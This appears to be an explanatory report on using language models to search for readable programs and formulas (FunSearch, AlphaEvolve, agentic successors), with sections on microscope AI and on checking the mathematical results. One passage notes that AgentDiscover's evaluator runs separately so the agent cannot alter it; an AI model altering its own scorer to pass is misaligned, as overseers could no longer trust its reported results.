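# Searching for readable programs with language models instead of distilling black boxes

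## Two ways to get a readable result from machine learning

In program search with language models, a language model writes short computer programs or equations, an automatic test scores them, and the model revises the best ones in repeated rounds. FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025), both from Google DeepMind, work this way. The result is code or a formula that a person can read, run and change. Most machine learning instead produces a neural network, a large collection of numerical weights in which nobody can simply look up a rule. Anyone who wants a rule from a network has to extract it after training.

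Online bin packing is a small problem that people can approach either way. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go immediately into a bin of fixed size. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. If the items are computing jobs and the bins are machines, this is a scheduling problem. The usual tool is a heuristic, a rule that tends to give good decisions but doesn't guarantee the best one. "First fit" puts the item into the first bin with enough room, and "best fit" puts it into the fullest bin that can still take it.

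An engineer could try to improve on these rules by training a neural network. The network receives the size of the new item and the space left in each bin, and outputs a choice of bin. Over many simulated runs, training adjusts the network's weights to favour choices that save bins. In their announcement of FunSearch, Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) say that neural networks can work on such problems but may take significant resources to deploy. The trained network is also a black box, because its behaviour depends on numerical weights that people cannot read as rules. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of neural networks, attributes this difficulty to how people build networks, since designers specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

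The engineer can still extract a rule from the network by recording many of its decisions and fitting a short formula or program to them. Here, distillation means only this step, though machine-learning researchers also use the word for training a small network to imitate a large one. Because the rule is fitted to the network's decisions, it copies the network's mistakes and adds its own wherever it doesn't match those decisions closely.

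Direct search looks for the rule from the start, without training a network first. It needs an evaluator, which is code that runs a candidate and returns its score. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023), which introduced FunSearch, applied this approach to bin packing. Each candidate is a short function that takes the new item and the remaining capacity of every bin and returns a number for each bin. The item goes into the bin with the highest number. The evaluator packs a set of sample problems with the candidate and measures how many bins it wasted. The search started from the best-fit heuristic.

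Several of the rules the search discovered share an idea that a person can state in one sentence: use the tightest bin only if the item nearly fills it, and otherwise choose a bin that will still have a useful amount of space. Suppose one bin has 32 units left and another has 60. An item of size 30 goes into the first. An item of size 25 would leave a gap of 7 there, which perhaps no later item will fill, so it goes into the second. On the smallest of four standard benchmark sets, best fit used 5.81% more bins than a theoretical lower bound, and a discovered rule used 5.30% more. On the set with the largest problems, the figures were 4.94% and 2.47%, although the search had only used problems of the smallest size. Romera-Paredes and colleagues compared these results with first fit and best fit but not with a trained network, so they do not show which route packs better.

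Direct search for a formula that fits data is called symbolic regression. A pendulum, for example, has a period of about 1 second at a length of 0.25 metres, 2 seconds at 1 metre and 4 seconds at 4 metres. Ordinary regression fits only the constants of an equation whose form is chosen in advance, such as a straight line. Symbolic regression also searches for the form, and here it should find that the period is about 2 times the square root of the length. Infinitely many other formulas fit the same three points, so the search usually scores formulas on simplicity as well as accuracy.

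### Genetic programming

Direct search is much older than language models. For decades its main form was genetic programming, which applies a simplified version of natural selection to a population of programs. A run begins with randomly assembled programs. The evaluator scores them, and programs with higher scores are more likely to become parents. Crossover swaps pieces between two parents, and mutation replaces a random piece of one parent with another random piece. The evaluator scores the offspring, and the cycle repeats until a program is good enough or the computing budget runs out.

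Random edits are the weak point. A program of 100 characters, each chosen from the 95 printable characters on a keyboard, has 9,400 variants that differ in one character and about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ that differ in exactly five. Most of these will not run, because a misspelt name or a missing bracket is enough to stop a program. According to *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* (2023), the huge number of possible variants is why most genetic programming uses larger edits that people design beforehand, such as inserting a whole if/else block, and stores the program as a tree instead of a string of text. Each operation in the tree branches into the values it acts on, so a computer can replace one branch with another without breaking the grammar.

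A grammatical edit can still ruin a program. Best fit gives each bin the score −(space − item), so it picks the bin that would have the least space left over. Deleting the minus sign makes the rule send every item to the emptiest bin, the opposite policy. *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with neural networks, where a small enough change to the weights produces a predictably small change in behaviour. Many useful changes to code also require several edits that only work together. For example, a new variable does nothing until another line uses it, and that line fails until the variable exists. A search that makes one random edit at a time and scores the program after each has little chance of getting past the half-finished version.

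Genetic programming produced results all the same. Alan Turing suggested evolving programs in 1950. The computer scientist John Koza patented a method for it in 1988 and established the field with a series of books beginning in 1992. By 2010 he had listed 77 results that he considered competitive with human work. At Cornell University, Michael Schmidt and his doctoral adviser Hod Lipson built Eureqa, a symbolic regression program that started with random equations, kept those that fitted the data better and varied them further. They released it for free in 2009, and over 80,000 people downloaded it. That year they also wrote of "distilling" natural laws from experimental data, but this report calls their method direct search because it fitted equations to the data without training a network first.

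Researchers had also evolved rules for online bin packing well before FunSearch. As Romera-Paredes and colleagues acknowledge, some of those rules matched first fit and best fit on generated problems, and versions with a memory of earlier items beat best fit. So searching for a readable packing rule was not new in 2023, but using a language model to make the edits was.

### Edits from a language model

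Training on large amounts of code exposes a language model to how people name variables, structure loops and repair mistakes. When asked to change a program, the model tends to return another program that runs, and it can make coordinated changes in several places. Unlike a random edit, it can also use comments and plain-language descriptions of the code's purpose.

Lehman and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, compared random mutation with a language model on a function that adds up four bits and returns the remainder after division by two. They introduced up to five bugs (four misnamed variables and a division by three instead of two), and each method had to fix them all in a single edit. The success rate of random mutation fell exponentially as they added bugs, and none of 100,000 attempts fixed all five. The language model, a small one with 300 million parameters trained on code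 changes from GitHub and the programmers' notes on them, was able to fix all five. Its success rate depended less on the number of bugs than on their variety, and dropped only when the bug in the division was added to the misnamed variables.

This test favours the language model. The random method was basic, as Lehman and colleagues point out, and more sophisticated ones exist. The model could read a description of the function's purpose, and repairing a well-known function is close to what its training data contained. The experiment does establish that the model can make coupled edits, which random mutation struggles to make.

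In their main experiment, Lehman and colleagues gave the model a harder task. They started from simple hand-written Python programs that each described a two-dimensional walking robot, and had the model revise them repeatedly while a simulator measured how well the robots moved. The search kept the best robot for each combination of height, width and mass. It produced hundreds of thousands of working programs in a domain that they say was absent from the model's original training. They argue that neither the model alone nor ordinary mutation could have come close to this result.

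FunSearch applied the approach to open problems in mathematics and to practical algorithms, using an off-the-shelf language model without further training for the task. Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe the model as a source of "diverse (syntactically correct) programs with occasionally interesting ideas", and credit the results to its combination with the evaluator and the evolutionary search. Two years later, AlphaEvolve extended the method from a single function to larger bodies of code.

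Training on human code also has a drawback. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models edit small robot-control programs hundreds of times in a row and accepted every valid edit, without scoring, to see where the edits alone would lead. In 87% of these chains, more than 93% of the edits produced a program structure that had already appeared in the chain. Most of the variation came from swapping details, such as "left" for "right", within the same template. Random edits to the same kind of program did not converge to a comparable degree. The experiment does not measure how much this tendency limits a real search, because a real search also uses scores to guide it towards other programs, and systems such as FunSearch take steps to keep their programs diverse. It does suggest that language models, although they produce fewer broken programs than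 random edits do, tend to return to familiar ones.

### Microscope AI and the safety motive

Part of the interest in readable results comes from AI safety. In 2019 the safety researcher Evan Hubinger wrote *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, his interpretation of the thinking of Chris Olah, who then led an OpenAI team that studied the internals of neural networks. It describes a proposal called microscope AI, in which researchers would train a model to predict some body of data, look inside it to find out what it had learned, and let people act on that knowledge. They would do this instead of building an agent, a system that acts in the world by itself. Olah's example is Google Translate. People normally use it for its translations, but as a microscope it would give them the knowledge of language implicit in its weights.

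Microscope AI depends on tools that can read a network's internals. Olah thought such tools were possible, but he also thought agents would probably outcompete microscope AI. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that some versions of microscope AI already work, but most scientists cannot use them because they require a rare combination of expertise in machine learning, interpretability and the subject being studied. Direct search also aims to produce knowledge that people can inspect before they act on it, but it doesn't require anyone to read a network's internals. This does not necessarily make it safe, since the search still uses a language model.

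### What is readable, and what is not

Only the final program is readable in these systems, not the language model that proposes the edits or the search process.

Fawzi and Romera Paredes write that FunSearch "isn't a black box", because it outputs programs that show how a solution comes about. That is a fair description of the output, but the language model that wrote the programs is a black box like any other large neural network, and its weights do not show why it suggested one edit and not another.

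The search process looks more open, though its records don't show why the model proposed a program. The loop is ordinary code, and its operators can log every prompt, program and score, so they can trace which program descended from which. These logs can be very large, since the published FunSearch results took around a million samples from the language model. Biases can also be hard to notice in them. Gurkan and colleagues found the convergence by counting program structures over long chains of edits, and it would be hard to see in any single edit.

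The final program is different because a reader does not need to trust, or even know, where it came from. The packing rule above does the same thing whether a person or a language model wrote it, and anyone can trace its decision for a given item. Tracing a program takes some care, though, because its comments and names can be unreliable. Lehman and colleagues found that their evolved robot programs often contained nonsensical comments, such as "acrylic of current (m)". In another program, a function called "make_sensor" adds joints to the robot's body and makes no sensor. It is a renamed and modified copy of a function that originally drew a square.

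## How a language model searches for programs

FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and their successors all repeat the same cycle of writing, scoring and revising programs. The details of the cycle determine how many attempts a search needs and what it costs. They also affect whether the result is a readable program or only something that a program helped to find.

### One cycle of FunSearch

The cap set problem from combinatorics illustrates the cycle well. It concerns vectors, which here are lists of n numbers that are each 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a collection of these vectors in which no three add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. For n = 2 there are nine vectors. The vectors (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. The vectors (0,0), (0,1) and (0,2) do not, because they add up to (0,3). The aim is to find the largest cap set for a given n. For n = 8 there are 6,561 vectors, and no computer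 could try every collection of them.

The user of FunSearch first writes the evaluator, which here checks that a collection is a cap set and returns its size. The user also writes a skeleton, the part of the program that stays fixed. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used a greedy skeleton for this problem. It calls a function named "priority", which gives every vector a number, and sorts the vectors from highest to lowest. It then goes down the list and adds each vector that doesn't break the rule.

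The search rewrites only the priority function. The initial version returns 0 for every vector, so the skeleton goes through the vectors in the order the computer lists them. If that is counting order, the result for n = 8 is a valid cap set of 2⁸ = 256 vectors. The best function from the search puts the vectors in an order that produces a cap set of 512.

In outline, the whole procedure looks like this:

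```
put the initial function on all 10 islands
repeat until the budget runs out:
    island = random choice among the 10
    low, high = two functions from island, in order of score
    prompt = low, renamed priority_v0
           + high, renamed priority_v1
           + an empty function named priority_v2
    repeat 4 times:
        new = the model's completion of priority_v2
        scores = results of running the skeleton with new
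        if new ran in time and gave a valid result:
            store new and its scores on the same island
    every 4 hours:
        clear the 5 islands whose best functions score lowest
        restart each with the best function of a surviving island
return the function with the highest score
```

An island is a separate population of functions. Within each island, FunSearch groups functions that have the same scores on all test inputs into clusters. It first picks a cluster, favouring high scores, and then a function from that cluster, favouring short ones. The chance of picking a cluster with score s is proportional to exp(s/T), where T is a "temperature" that starts at 0.1, falls towards zero over 30,000 programs and then jumps back to 0.1. At T = 0.1, a cluster is about 2.7 times as likely to be picked as one that scores 0.1 lower, and about 22,000 times as likely as one that scores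 one point lower. When scores differ by whole points, as the sizes of cap sets do, an island therefore builds almost entirely on its best functions, and much of the variety must come from keeping the islands separate.

The prompt contains hardly any instructions. Comments in the code describe the second function as an improved version of the first, and the empty function as an improved version of the second. A model trained to continue code will tend to continue the series. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used Codey, a Google model for writing code, and preferred a fast model to a better but slower one because the search needs many samples.

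FunSearch then runs every new function. For cap sets, each function gets 30 seconds and 2 gigabytes of memory, and FunSearch discards it if it crashes, exceeds a limit or produces an invalid set. In a typical setup, 15 copies of the language model wrote functions while about 150 ordinary processors tested them.

Resets deal with islands that have stopped improving. Romera-Paredes and colleagues compare each island to a small, separate experiment. Clearing the weaker half of the islands ends the experiments that are stuck and gives their computing time to copies of the successful ones.

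Even so, results vary from run to run. All ten runs on one type of bin-packing problem beat first fit and best fit, but only 4 of 140 runs found the cap set of size 512. For a related problem, Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that an experiment with two million samples takes two days and costs $800 to $1,400 on rented machines. The estimate assumes StarCoder, a free model that did slightly worse than Codey in their tests. When only a few runs in a hundred succeed, getting one success can cost many times as much as a single run.

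### What AlphaEvolve changed

AlphaEvolve keeps this cycle but relaxes most of its limits. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, compare the two systems as follows.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code that evolves | One Python function | A whole file, in any language |
| Length | Up to 10–20 lines | Up to hundreds of lines |
| Samples from the model | Millions | Thousands are enough |
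| Choice of model | Small models; larger ones bring no benefit | Stronger models bring better results |
| Content of the prompt | Earlier solutions | Earlier solutions, feedback and background material |
| Time to score a program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many specialised chips in parallel |
| Scores | One | Several at once |

These are the developers' descriptions of typical use, not measurements on a shared problem. Fewer samples don't necessarily mean less computing, because each one comes from a larger model and evaluating a single program can take around 100 hours of computing time.

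To use AlphaEvolve on existing code, the user places a comment before and after each block that the search may change. Everything outside these blocks serves as the skeleton. The language model quotes the exact lines to replace and supplies new ones, and ordinary software makes the substitution, so the model can change a long file without writing it all out again. In an example from Novikov and colleagues, the code trains an image classifier. One edit enlarges the network from three blocks of layers to six, and another changes the training method to suit. For short programs, the user can ask for a complete rewrite instead.

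AlphaEvolve used two Gemini models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the faster one, made many suggestions, while the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro made fewer but better ones. Their prompts can include equations, research papers and the results of earlier programs. A language model also writes extra instructions for the prompts, and AlphaEvolve evolves these alongside the programs, in a separate database.

A new program can be tested in stages, starting with small tests that take little compute and moving on to harder ones only if it does well. The user can also have a language model grade qualities that are difficult to define in code, such as simplicity. These grades can help steer the search towards readable programs, although the language model judging readability is itself a black box.

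Several scores can guide the search at once. Novikov and colleagues found that this often helps even when the user cares about only one score. They suggest that programs that excel on different scores tend to have different structures, so including these programs in prompts leads the model to propose more varied ones.

AlphaEvolve's archive combines islands with ideas from MAP-Elites, a method for keeping diverse solutions. MAP-Elites divides solutions into cells according to chosen features and keeps the best one in each cell. If the feature is length, a 15-line program with a score of 80 keeps its place even if a 200-line program scores 95, because the two are in different cells. Only another short program with a score above 80 can replace it. Keeping weaker programs is useful because they can contain ideas that later improve stronger ones. The robot search by Lehman and colleagues also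 used MAP-Elites, with height, width and mass as the features.

### Objects, constructors and search programs

Before searching for a mathematical object such as a cap set, researchers must decide what the evolving code should represent. The most direct option, and the classical approach, is to evolve the object itself, written out as text, but this is unwieldy for large objects.

FunSearch instead evolves a constructor program, which builds the object from scratch. A few lines of code can describe a very large object if the object has a regular structure. For example, one of the sets from FunSearch contains more than 200,000 vectors, and the program that generates it is a few lines long.

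Romera-Paredes and colleagues compared this approach with a conventional solver that looks for the object directly. The task was to find admissible sets of five sizes. An admissible set is a collection of vectors that shows how to combine small cap sets into a large one. They ran 1,024 copies of the solver in parallel for at least 50 hours each. Without extra help, the solver found only the smallest size, while FunSearch found four of the five. With constraints that a mathematician had worked out by hand, the solver found three. FunSearch found all five once the researchers restricted its search to a symmetry they had noticed in one of its programs.

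AlphaEvolve can also evolve a program that searches for the object within a fixed time. In many of its mathematical runs, each new program received the best object found so far and had about 1,000 seconds to improve it. Early programs tended to be good at making large gains from a poor start, and later ones at making fine adjustments. Novikov and colleagues hypothesize that constructors suit problems with highly symmetric solutions, because the code can be short, and that search programs suit problems whose solutions lack symmetry.

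The choice between a constructor program and a search program affects readability. A constructor program describes the object, so a reader may learn from it why the object works, whereas a search program describes only how to look for one. When several search programs have improved an object in turn, even the last one does not explain the object, because it started from what the earlier ones had produced.

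AlphaEvolve, for example, searched for ways to multiply two grids of numbers with as few individual multiplications as possible. It started from a standard optimisation program and revised it until the program found better multiplication schemes. The evaluator ran each version from several random starting points and recorded the lowest number of multiplications, along with the share of runs that reached it. Including that share meant a more reliable program could score higher even when the lowest number stayed the same. The program behind one set of results came from 15 successive edits, which changed how it chose starting values, measured error and adjusted its guesses. The code is readable, but the useful result for mathematicians is the multiplication scheme.

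### Which parts of the loop matter

Both teams tested their designs with ablations, rerunning the system with one component removed at a time. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used the largest of the five admissible sets and ran each version five times. The complete system found the full set in two runs. With one earlier function in the prompt instead of two, it succeeded once. It never succeeded without the skeleton, without evolution or with a single island. Five runs are too few to distinguish two successes from one, but the average size of the sets shows the same pattern, and it fell most without the skeleton or without evolution.

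They also replaced the language model with random edits, which they designed by hand and tuned with some of FunSearch's best programs in mind. The random edits did clearly worse and stopped improving, even after more than 50 million programs. They still did better than expected, and the researchers take this as a sign that the skeleton and the evolutionary loop contribute a lot. StarCoder never found the full set either, but its sets were large enough to improve on the previous best mathematical bound.

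Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on matrix multiplication and the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. Results on both problems were worse when they removed evolution or the background material in the prompt. Results on matrix multiplication were also worse when they didn't evolve the prompts, used only a small language model, or let the search change just one function. The results are averages over three runs.

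In both studies, "without evolution" meant giving the model the same initial program every time, so the comparisons show that it helps to build on earlier successes. A much simpler loop could also do this by keeping the best program and asking the model to improve it, so the comparisons don't show that a search needs islands, archives or elaborate rules for choosing parents.

### Evolution against simpler loops

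Later studies have tested simpler alternatives, and several found that more elaborate designs add little. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by Gupta and colleagues, also from 2026, that gave 30 fixed search strategies equal budgets. None was reliably better than a simple baseline across models and problems, and the complete recipe of OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, came last.

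In *The Little Scientist*, independent researcher Smith (2026) built a loop that made a language model follow the scientific method. In each round, the model stated a hypothesis, predicted a result, wrote code, tested it and compared the outcome with the prediction. A second agent proposed a new perspective when progress stalled. The task was to write a program that finds the short DNA patterns that certain proteins bind to. The loop produced a program that beat a standard tool and ran 11 times faster.

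Smith then tested whether the scientific method was responsible for the success, and registered the plan in advance. The test compared ten versions of the loop with repeated sampling, in which the same model writes each program without seeing its earlier attempts. Seven of the ten did not beat repeated sampling. The complete loop scored lower than sampling and used seven to eight times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes. The best results came from a minimal loop that showed the model only the problem, the required interface and its last attempt. On separate test data, the scores of the best program from any loop and the best from sampling differed by less than 0.002.

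Smith's results come from a single-author study of one task, and they are stronger evidence against formal reasoning steps than against evolution. Smith concludes that such research amounts to "sampling, selection, and remixing", and that systems like AlphaEvolve were right to rely on populations of programs and outside selection.

*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) describes an experiment that needs more caution. Its loop keeps only the best program instead of a population, and prompts Claude Fable 5.1 for a complete replacement in each round. The task was to fit a given number of circles into a square while maximizing the sum of their radii. The results beat ten records on Packomania, a website that collects the best known packings, in about eight hours on a home computer and at a cost of $27.72 in model fees.

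However, according to the log, the starting program had already beaten all ten records before the first paid call to the model. The loop then raised the total score over 12 problems by about 1%, from 59.39 to 59.98. Nearly all of that gain came in the first five rounds, which cost $4.96. The other nine rounds cost $22.76 and added 0.02. Sander shows that a very simple loop can improve a program cheaply for a while, but the broken records are better evidence that the old records were weak than that the loop is effective.

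These findings are compatible with the ablations if the value of evolution depends on how far a good program is from what the model can write in one attempt. On the admissible sets, the small models of 2023 needed a very large number of steps to build up good functions. For DNA patterns, the standard methods are well documented and the models are stronger, so a single attempt can come close to the best result. No study here varies that distance directly, so this explanation remains a conjecture. It makes sense to try repeated sampling and a one-program loop with the same budget before crediting a result to a more complicated search.

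### Choosing parents and training the model

Many later systems keep the evolutionary loop but modify it to get better results from each sample. ShinkaEvolve changes how the loop selects parents, rejects new programs that are too similar to old ones, and learns which of several language models to use. According to Smith, it achieved leading results on several tasks with as few as 150 samples. CodeEvolve, an open-source system, combines islands with a variant of MAP-Elites and prompts that draw on several earlier programs. Its developers report that it matched or beat AlphaEvolve on five of nine problems.

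Such refinements don't always give better results for the same money. Farahbakhsh and colleagues ran several systems with the same model, Claude Opus 5, on a task from Anthropic in which a program has to finish a calculation in as few processor cycles as possible. ShinkaEvolve was behind OpenEvolve at $25, $50, $75 and $100 of model fees, and moved ahead only at $118, with 1,156 cycles against 1,174. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

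FunSearch and AlphaEvolve leave the language model's weights fixed, so the model learns about a problem only through its prompts. ThetaEvolve (2025) and TTT-Discover (2026) also train the model during the search, using the scores of its programs as the training signal, so that later suggestions come from a model adapted to the problem.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues make an indirect comparison between the published results of TTT-Discover, which trained an open model with 120 billion parameters during the search, and new runs of CORAL, a system in which agents direct the search. CORAL used the newer GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 without further training. TTT-Discover scored better on seven of the eight tasks with scores for both. This suggests that training during the search can make up for a weaker model, but the comparison leaves out the cost of training, so it doesn't show which approach is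 more economical. Training the model doesn't make the resulting program harder to read, but repeating a step of the search requires the model's weights exactly as they were at that step.

### Agents that run their own experiments

In FunSearch, the language model is given two functions and writes a third, but it doesn't run any code or play any part in what happens to the new function. In newer systems, the model works as an agent that runs code and uses the results to choose its next step.

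*AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives each island an agent of this kind. The agent can write and run up to ten experiments before it submits a program for official scoring. The method keeps the islands, the exchange of good programs between them and a MAP-Elites archive.

One of their test problems was online bin packing, with bins of size 150 and items between 20 and 100. In one run, the agent first generated 400 sequences of items to examine how best fit wastes space. It found that 58% of the waste came from bins with less than 20 units left, too little for any item to fit. It then estimated how much space a bin would end up wasting, given the space it had left. Below 20 units, all of it would be wasted. Above that, the expected waste soon fell to between 7 and 11 units.

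The agent turned these estimates into a rule that puts each item where it reduces expected waste the most. Suppose an item of size 30 can go into a bin with 45 units left or one with 70. In the first bin, it would leave 15 units that no item can fill, raising expected waste from perhaps 9 to 15. In the second, it would leave 40 and hardly change expected waste, so the rule puts it there. FunSearch's packing rules also avoid small gaps, but here the agent's experiments record the reasoning behind the rule. The final version is slightly less transparent because the agent adjusted the 13 numbers that define the waste curve until the rule performed well. The agent's first submission reduced the excess over the theoretical minimum number of bins from 6.55% to 5.39%.

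Peng and colleagues compared AgenticEvolve with an otherwise identical version that could not run experiments, using three inexpensive language models and five runs for each setting. On the smallest standard benchmark, where best fit has an excess of 5.8% and FunSearch's rule 5.3%, AgenticEvolve averaged between 2.9% and 4.1%, depending on the model. Without experiments, the averages were 5.1% to 5.6%. OpenEvolve did about as well as the version without experiments on both this problem and a factory scheduling task. The advantage therefore seems to come from the experiments rather than the agent's longer memory of the search.

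The experiments made each run several times as expensive, but AgenticEvolve still averaged at most $4.48 per run in every setting. With two of the three models, it reached OpenEvolve's final quality for $0.08 to $0.19, while a complete OpenEvolve run cost $0.64 to $3.06. With the third model, the two systems performed about equally at the same cost. These figures cover only language model fees, whereas the FunSearch estimate also includes the cost of the processors that test the programs.

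AgentDiscover goes further and lets the agent choose the search strategy. It stores all earlier ideas and programs in a database, and the agent decides which to look up, which to develop and when to abandon a direction. The agent can apply the MAP-Elites rule with a single query, or ignore it. When the agent stalls, or when its record of the conversation takes too much compute to process, a new session starts with an empty memory and the same database. The evaluator runs separately so that the agent can't alter it.

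Farahbakhsh and colleagues compared systems at equal cost, spending between $10 and $200 per task. On the processor task, AgentDiscover reached 1,016 cycles for $25, while the best of the other systems reached 1,098 with the full $118. AgentDiscover also had the best score on four of five programming contests, and CORAL won the fifth. The researchers corrected flaws in some of the evaluators from earlier work before making these comparisons. Each figure, like the other results in their main tables, comes from one run. In a separate test with five runs per setting, four agents working in parallel found good programs sooner than one agent, but had no clear advantage when the same amount was spent.

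Leaving the strategy to an agent makes the search itself harder to understand. In FunSearch, anyone can read the formula that selects the parents. In AgentDiscover, the database shows which programs the agent built on, but the language model chose them. Farahbakhsh and colleagues have not yet analysed which strategies their agents follow, or whether the agents use the classical ones.

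## What the searches found in mathematics and how it was checked

Most of the mathematical results from FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are finite objects, such as a list of vectors or an arrangement of spheres, that beat the previous best example. Anyone can check such an object directly against its definition. Other results rest on rounded decimal numbers, which need error bounds, or make a claim about infinitely many cases, which needs a proof.

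### Cap sets

To check a cap set, a person needs only the list of vectors and the rule that no three of them may add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. The vectors (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) contain four groups of three:

| Three vectors | Sum |
|---|---|
| (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) | (1,1) |
| (0,0), (0,1), (1,1) | (1,2) |
| (0,0), (1,0), (1,1) | (2,1) |
| (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | (2,2) |

None of the sums has a multiple of 3 in both positions, so this is a cap set. FunSearch's set of 512 vectors in dimension 8 contains about 22 million groups of three, but a computer does not need to check them all. For any two vectors, only one other vector would complete a forbidden group, so the computer can go through the 130,816 pairs and check whether the set contains that vector.

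A sceptic can write this check from scratch in a few lines, without running FunSearch or the program that built the set. The check works whether or not the language model understood the problem, and an independent version would also expose an error in FunSearch's own evaluator. It shows that 512 is a lower bound for dimension 8, but not that it is the maximum. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to dimension 6.

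The previous best was 496, built by combining smaller cap sets in a complicated way. In dimensions 3 to 7, FunSearch only matched the best known sizes. Romera-Paredes and colleagues simplified the winning program by hand into an explicit construction, which builds the set from four groups of 128 vectors.

Mathematicians care more about how fast the maximum grows with the dimension. Attaching every vector of one cap set to every vector of another produces a larger cap set, so the four vectors in dimension 2 give 16 in dimension 4, 64 in dimension 6, and so on. The size quadruples every two dimensions, a growth rate of 2 per dimension. A cap set of size c in dimension n guarantees a growth rate of c^(1/n). The capacity is the highest growth rate that cap sets can reach.

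The set of 512 guarantees a rate of only 2.181, below the 2.196 given by the long-known set of 112 vectors in dimension 6. FunSearch raised the lower bound on the capacity by finding new admissible sets, which show how to combine small cap sets into large ones. The first moved the bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. Two more, which used a symmetry noticed in the code, raised it to 2.2194 and then 2.2202. A computer can check each admissible set exactly, and an existing theorem then converts it into a bound on the capacity.

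Romera-Paredes and colleagues call this the largest improvement in 20 years but note that it is still far from the best upper bound, 2.756. The improvement closed about 0.4% of the gap. In roughly 700 dimensions, the new rate guarantees a cap set twice as large as the old rate does.

### Spheres and networks

AlphaEvolve's result on the kissing number problem is equally easy to check. In a plane, six coins fit around a coin of the same size. In 11 dimensions, the previous best known arrangement had 592 spheres touching the central one, and Novikov and colleagues report one with 593.

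The arrangement consists of 593 points with whole-number coordinates. The distance between any two points is greater than the distance from the centre to any point. In a triangle formed by the centre and two points, the side between the two points is therefore the longest, so the angle at the centre is more than 60 degrees. Two equal spheres that touch a central sphere of the same size don't overlap if the angle between them is at least 60 degrees, so all 593 fit. The squared distances are also whole numbers, so a computer can compare all 175,528 pairs without rounding.

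A gain of one sphere is typical of problems that people have worked on for decades, such as finding Ramsey numbers. Any group of six people contains three who all know each other or three who are all strangers. This isn't true of every group of five. If five people sit in a circle and each knows only their two neighbours, the group contains neither. The Ramsey number R(3,3) is therefore 6. R(3,13) is the smallest group size that guarantees three mutual acquaintances or 13 mutual strangers, and nobody knows its exact value.

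In *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures: Ramsey Numbers* (2026), Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta used AlphaEvolve to raise the lower bounds for five Ramsey numbers by one each. The bound for R(3,13) rose from 60 to 61. The evidence is a network of 60 people with neither three mutual acquaintances nor 13 mutual strangers. Checking this network takes more work than checking a cap set, because 60 people form about five trillion groups of 13. Standard algorithms can rule out most of these groups without listing them and still give an exact answer.

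### Multiplying 4 by 4 matrices

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. The usual way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications, because each of the 16 entries in the result is a sum of four products. Multiplying sums of entries can reduce the number of multiplications.

Multiplying complex numbers shows the trick on a smaller scale. The product of a + bi and c + di has the real part ac − bd and the imaginary part ad + bc, and computing these directly takes four multiplications. Since ad + bc equals (a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd, the three products ac, bd and (a + b)(c + d) are enough. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a similar trick that multiplies 2 by 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 by 4 matrix is a 2 by 2 grid of 2 by 2 blocks, so using his method for both the grid and the blocks takes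 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

Finding such tricks is a problem of tensor decomposition. The tensor, T, is a three-dimensional table. For 4 by 4 matrices, it has one cell for each combination of an entry i of the first matrix, an entry j of the second and an entry k of the result, or 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 cells. A cell contains 1 if the product of entries i and j is one of the terms added to give entry k, and 0 otherwise.

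Each multiplication in a method corresponds to three lists of 16 weights. The lists u and v state how to add up the entries of the two matrices before multiplying, and w states how much of the product goes into each entry of the result. A method with R multiplications is correct if, for every cell,

u₁(i)v₁(j)w₁(k) + … + u_R(i)v_R(j)w_R(k) = T(i,j,k).

The smallest possible R is the rank of the tensor. Finding a low R is hard, and even for 3 by 3 matrices nobody knows the minimum. Checking a proposed method only requires computing 4,096 sums.

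The programs that AlphaEvolve evolved searched for the weights by numerical optimisation, which produces values such as 0.4998 and sums that are only approximately right. An approximate sum isn't enough, because for some tensors a sum with too few terms can come as close as one likes without ever being exact. The evaluator therefore rounded every weight to the nearest integer or half-integer, so that 0.4998 became 0.5, and then tested whether each of the 4,096 equations held exactly. Novikov and colleagues also asked the language model for programs that produce nearly whole numbers, and the evolved program penalised weights far from integers and half-integers.

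The best result for 4 by 4 matrices has 48 multiplications and uses complex numbers. AlphaEvolve also improved the records for 13 other combinations of sizes. For a 4 by 5 matrix times a 5 by 6 matrix, for example, it reduced the number of multiplications from 93 to 90. It matched but did not beat the records for 3 by 3 matrices (23) and 5 by 5 matrices (93).

### Was 48 new?

Novikov and colleagues describe the 48 multiplications as the first improvement on Strassen's method in this setting in 56 years. An obvious objection is that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed. In 1968 Shmuel Winograd had pointed out that

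x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂.

The left side has two multiplications and the right side has three, but two of those three can be reused in a matrix product, because x₁x₂ depends only on a row of the first matrix and y₁y₂ only on a column of the second. For 4 by 4 matrices, the 16 entries take 32 multiplications, the rows take 8 and the columns take 8, so the total is also 48.

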